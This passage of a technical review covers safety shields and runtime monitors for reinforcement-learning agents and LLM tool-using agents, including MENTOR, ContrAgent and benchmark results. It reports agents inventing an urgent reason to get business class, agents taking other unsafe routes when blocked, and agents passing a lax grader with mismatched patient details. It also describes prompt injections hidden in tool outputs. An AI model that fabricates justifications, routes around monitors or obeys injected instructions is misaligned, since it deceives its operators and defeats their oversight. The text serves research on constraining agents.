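At that point a checker pauses the agent and runs the repair method by Buckworth and colleagues, which weakens the assumptions and, if necessary, the guarantees. The repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. The solver then computes a new shield from the repaired rule.

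| In a mine where both can occur | Reward | Met the repaired guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, fixed shield with both original guarantees | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Controller synthesised from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

The synthesised controller also complied, but it follows one fixed strategy, while the shielded agent can learn which permitted actions earn more reward. The measure of success favours the adaptive shield because the fixed shield did not have the repaired guarantees.

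The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. During evaluation, oxygen ran out twice as fast below a certain level. Fixed shields with the old oxygen model failed almost every time, while the adaptive shield always succeeded. The adaptive shield earned a reward of 59, compared with 76 for a shield that had the correct model from the start. With only five training runs each, this difference could be due to chance.

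Georgescu and colleagues conclude that the agent can always continue safely after a repair. This does not follow from their theorem, which states only that the new specification is realisable, meaning that a controller could win from the initial state. For example, a submarine may already be too deep to surface in time when the agent discovers that oxygen is running out faster than expected.

### Making the agent pursue the goal

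Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present a shield that also enforces progress. It uses a strategy template, which describes many winning strategies at once by marking three kinds of move in the game:

- **Unsafe moves**, which the agent must never make.
- **Moves to give up eventually**, which it may make only finitely often.
- **Live groups**. If the agent has the chance to make a move from such a group infinitely often, it must do so infinitely often.

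When the crossing robot is heading for C, "enter B when it is free" forms one live group and "go from B to C" forms another.

The policy has to supply a probability for each action. The shield sets the probability of unsafe moves to zero. For a live group, it counts the number n of opportunities the agent has missed since its last move from the group. It adds γn to the probability of each move in the group, where γ controls how strongly the shield intervenes, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Finally, it removes any action with probability at or below a threshold θ and rescales again.

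Suppose the robot's policy enters a free B with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays in A, with γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After ten missed opportunities, the probability of entering is 1.01/2, or about 50%. After 188, the probability of staying has fallen to 5%, so the shield removes that option and the robot has to enter.

Anand and colleagues prove that, for any LTL specification, the shielded agent meets the specification from every winning state. If the environment's choices are modelled as random, the guarantee holds with probability 1. They also prove that small enough values of γ and θ make the loss of reward arbitrarily small, provided that the policy was trained on rewards that count less the later they arrive and that every state is winning. But small values can also cause long delays. With γ = 0.001, the robot could miss 18,800 opportunities before it had to enter B.

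### Synthesis, monitoring and hand-written rules

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a program with certain arguments, such as booking a flight from Toronto to Chicago. The agent chooses the call and the environment determines the result, so the two play the same kind of game as the robot and the people. Most systems that constrain such agents do not solve this game, however. The slower robot beside an empty B shows the difference:

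| Method | When it blocks an action | May the slower robot enter B? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Its condition matches. | Only if nobody thought to forbid it. |
| Monitor | No possible continuation would satisfy the specification. | Yes, because people might stay away. |
| Synthesised shield | The environment could force a violation. | No. |

A monitor that lets the robot in may find at the next step that people are arriving and every remaining move is a violation.

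AgentSpec is a language for hand-written rules about agents. *VIGIL* (2026) is a monitor that makes each decision with one constraint-solver query about the calls so far. *SiLR* (2026) simulates the proposed call before allowing it, but looks only one step ahead. CaMeLoT checks the agent's whole plan before execution. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes it as the closest work on plan verification.

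Blocking an agent's unsafe actions does not by itself get the task done. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Most of the survey's main findings rest on one or two studies each, and it rates the evidence for them as very weak.

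### MENTOR

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) adapts strategy templates to tool calls. The system takes as input a manual written for human staff and a list of the available tools with their arguments. In the main example, the manual requires staff to check the distance before booking a trip and forbids flights under 500 kilometres. It allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

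Language models translate the manual once, before any task begins, into two kinds of rule. Temporal requirements in LTLf govern the order of calls. For a trip from x to y, the distance rule is

¬book(x, y) W check(x, y),

so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. Argument constraints govern values such as the travel class, and a constraint solver can handle them even if an argument may be any text or number.

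MENTOR then builds a game from the temporal requirements and computes a template that marks unsafe calls and calls that make progress. Ending the task counts as unsafe while a duty is open, for example while the agent still has to book the trip. At run time, MENTOR handles each proposed call as follows:

1. If the call is unsafe at this point, MENTOR blocks it, quotes the rule and names a call that has to come first.
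2. If the arguments break a constraint, it blocks the call and suggests corrected arguments.
3. Otherwise it runs the call, and adds a reminder if any duties are still open.

An agent that requests business class without an urgent reason is therefore told to book economy. AgentSpec blocked this request in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative, and five runs ended without a flight. Agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason.

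If engineers can access the model's word-by-word probabilities, MENTOR can also prevent the model from writing the name of an unsafe tool and make useful calls more likely. As in the STARs method, this increase in likelihood grows the longer the agent goes without making a useful call.

The main benchmark, MANTRA, has four domains with 43 to 57 tasks each. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which all five runs complied, using text feedback only:

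| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Llama 3.1, a small open model, often failed to follow the text feedback. Changing its word probabilities raised its results from 5–21% to 30–57%. MENTOR also usually beat the other guards, although AgentSpec did slightly better on single runs with one model in two domains.

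MENTOR's guarantee is weaker than the crossing controller's. Anand and colleagues define a tool call as safe if a compliant way to finish the task still exists after it. The agent may be unable to force such an ending, and often no agent could, since a booking tool, for example, may fail every time. The text feedback on making progress is also only advice. In the MANTRA tests, MENTOR let agents end a task after 25 calls even if duties were still open.

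### ContrAgent

ContrAgent, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, presented in September, is a monitor. Its input is a library of assume-guarantee contracts in LTLf about the sequence of tool calls. In the experiments, a language model helped write the contracts and people reviewed them. After each event, every contract has one of three values:

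- **Idle:** the assumption has failed for good, so the contract no longer requires anything.
- **Fail:** the guarantee can no longer hold, although the assumption still can.
- **Active:** neither of these has happened, though a duty may be pending.

ContrAgent blocks a call that would make a contract fail. For example, if a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42, ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund even if the agent has approval. If another contract requires a confirmation after each refund, that duty stays pending until the agent sends one. ContrAgent reminds the agent of pending duties at the end of the session, and the contract fails if the agent still does not act.

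Because ContrAgent checks each contract separately, it can let an agent reach a state where every possible next action violates a contract. Suppose one contract requires the agent's next call after a refund to log it, and another requires the next call to notify the customer. Each contract alone can still be met after a refund, so ContrAgent allows the refund and then has to block whatever the agent does next. The check for conflicts within the library would not detect this conflict, because a run without refunds satisfies both contracts. A shield synthesised from both contracts together would block the refund until someone corrected the contracts.

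Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, the benchmark that MENTOR's evaluation used under the name AgentOrca. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains. Some tasks were permitted, and the agent had to refuse the others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
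| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model as the agent, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks and ContrAgent still blocked 98%, although the agent completed fewer permitted tasks. The same contracts did less well on recorded runs from 23 models, catching about 75% of the unsafe runs overall and only 55% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 98% from the live test may be an overestimate.

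A further test replayed recorded attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other tool outputs. For GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. But ContrAgent learned which recipients and other targets were legitimate partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have. Across all the models tested, 82% of the attacks ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call for it to block.

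Xiao and colleagues also used contracts to score recorded customer-service conversations in three domains. Claude 3.7 reached the correct outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, but it broke a contract at least once on every one of those tasks. Nearly all its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded from the scoring, it completed 19% to 59% of tasks correctly and without violations in all four attempts.

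### From calls and text to propositions

All these methods work with propositions such as "the distance is under 500 kilometres", but agents and tools produce calls, numbers and free text. If a tool reports 450 kilometres and MENTOR records this as 500 or more, the shield will apply its rules correctly and still permit a flight that the manual forbids.

The mapping is easiest when the propositions refer directly to structured data. Constraints in *AgentLTL* (2026) refer to tools and their typed arguments, and the recorded call and response determine whether each constraint holds. ContrAgent likewise uses fixed tests, such as whether the agent called a tool or whether an amount exceeds a limit. These tests caused few errors on SOPBench. When Xiao and colleagues corrected the most influential proposition by hand, detection of unsafe runs rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%. Most of the missed runs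 broke rules that no contract covered.

The tests also have to check the right data. In one hospital benchmark, an agent looks up a patient's insurance and other details and then registers the patient. Anand and colleagues found that the benchmark's scoring program did not check the arguments of the agent's calls. In 68% of the runs it counted as successful for an unshielded Qwen3 agent, the agent had registered patients with details that did not match the lookups. With MENTOR's text feedback, no successful run had this fault.

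Free text is harder to handle, so MENTOR uses a separate language model, the labeler, to extract the facts of the task and assign each free-text tool result a label from a short list. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, two agents complied in all three runs on about 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. With open models not specially trained as labelers, this fell to between 2% and 9%. Without any shield, the same agents had complied on 33% and 23% of the tasks under a stricter test that required compliance in all five runs, so a poor labeler was much worse than no shield. A small model that the team trained as a labeler reached 68% and 60%. In the retail domain, the choice of labeler mattered little.

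Rules that are too general can also raise false alarms. Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues ran a monitor on recorded agent runs in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Their generic duties triggered on 29.3% of harmless runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026).

For robots, researchers have begun to include mapping errors in the guarantee. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use labelled data to estimate a range for each of a sensor's error rates. Their shield tracks the situations the robot might be in, given what it has observed, and allows only actions that are safe enough given those possibilities. If the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, then with high probability every allowed action meets a stated minimum level of safety over a limited number of steps. *Conformal Safety Shielding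 for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes how such caution can leave the robot in a state where the shield allows no action.

A similar guarantee for MENTOR would require measured error rates for its labeler. These rates would be hard to keep current, because they can change whenever a tool returns a new kind of text. The labeler also reads the same tool outputs as the agent, so instructions an attacker hides in them might mislead both.
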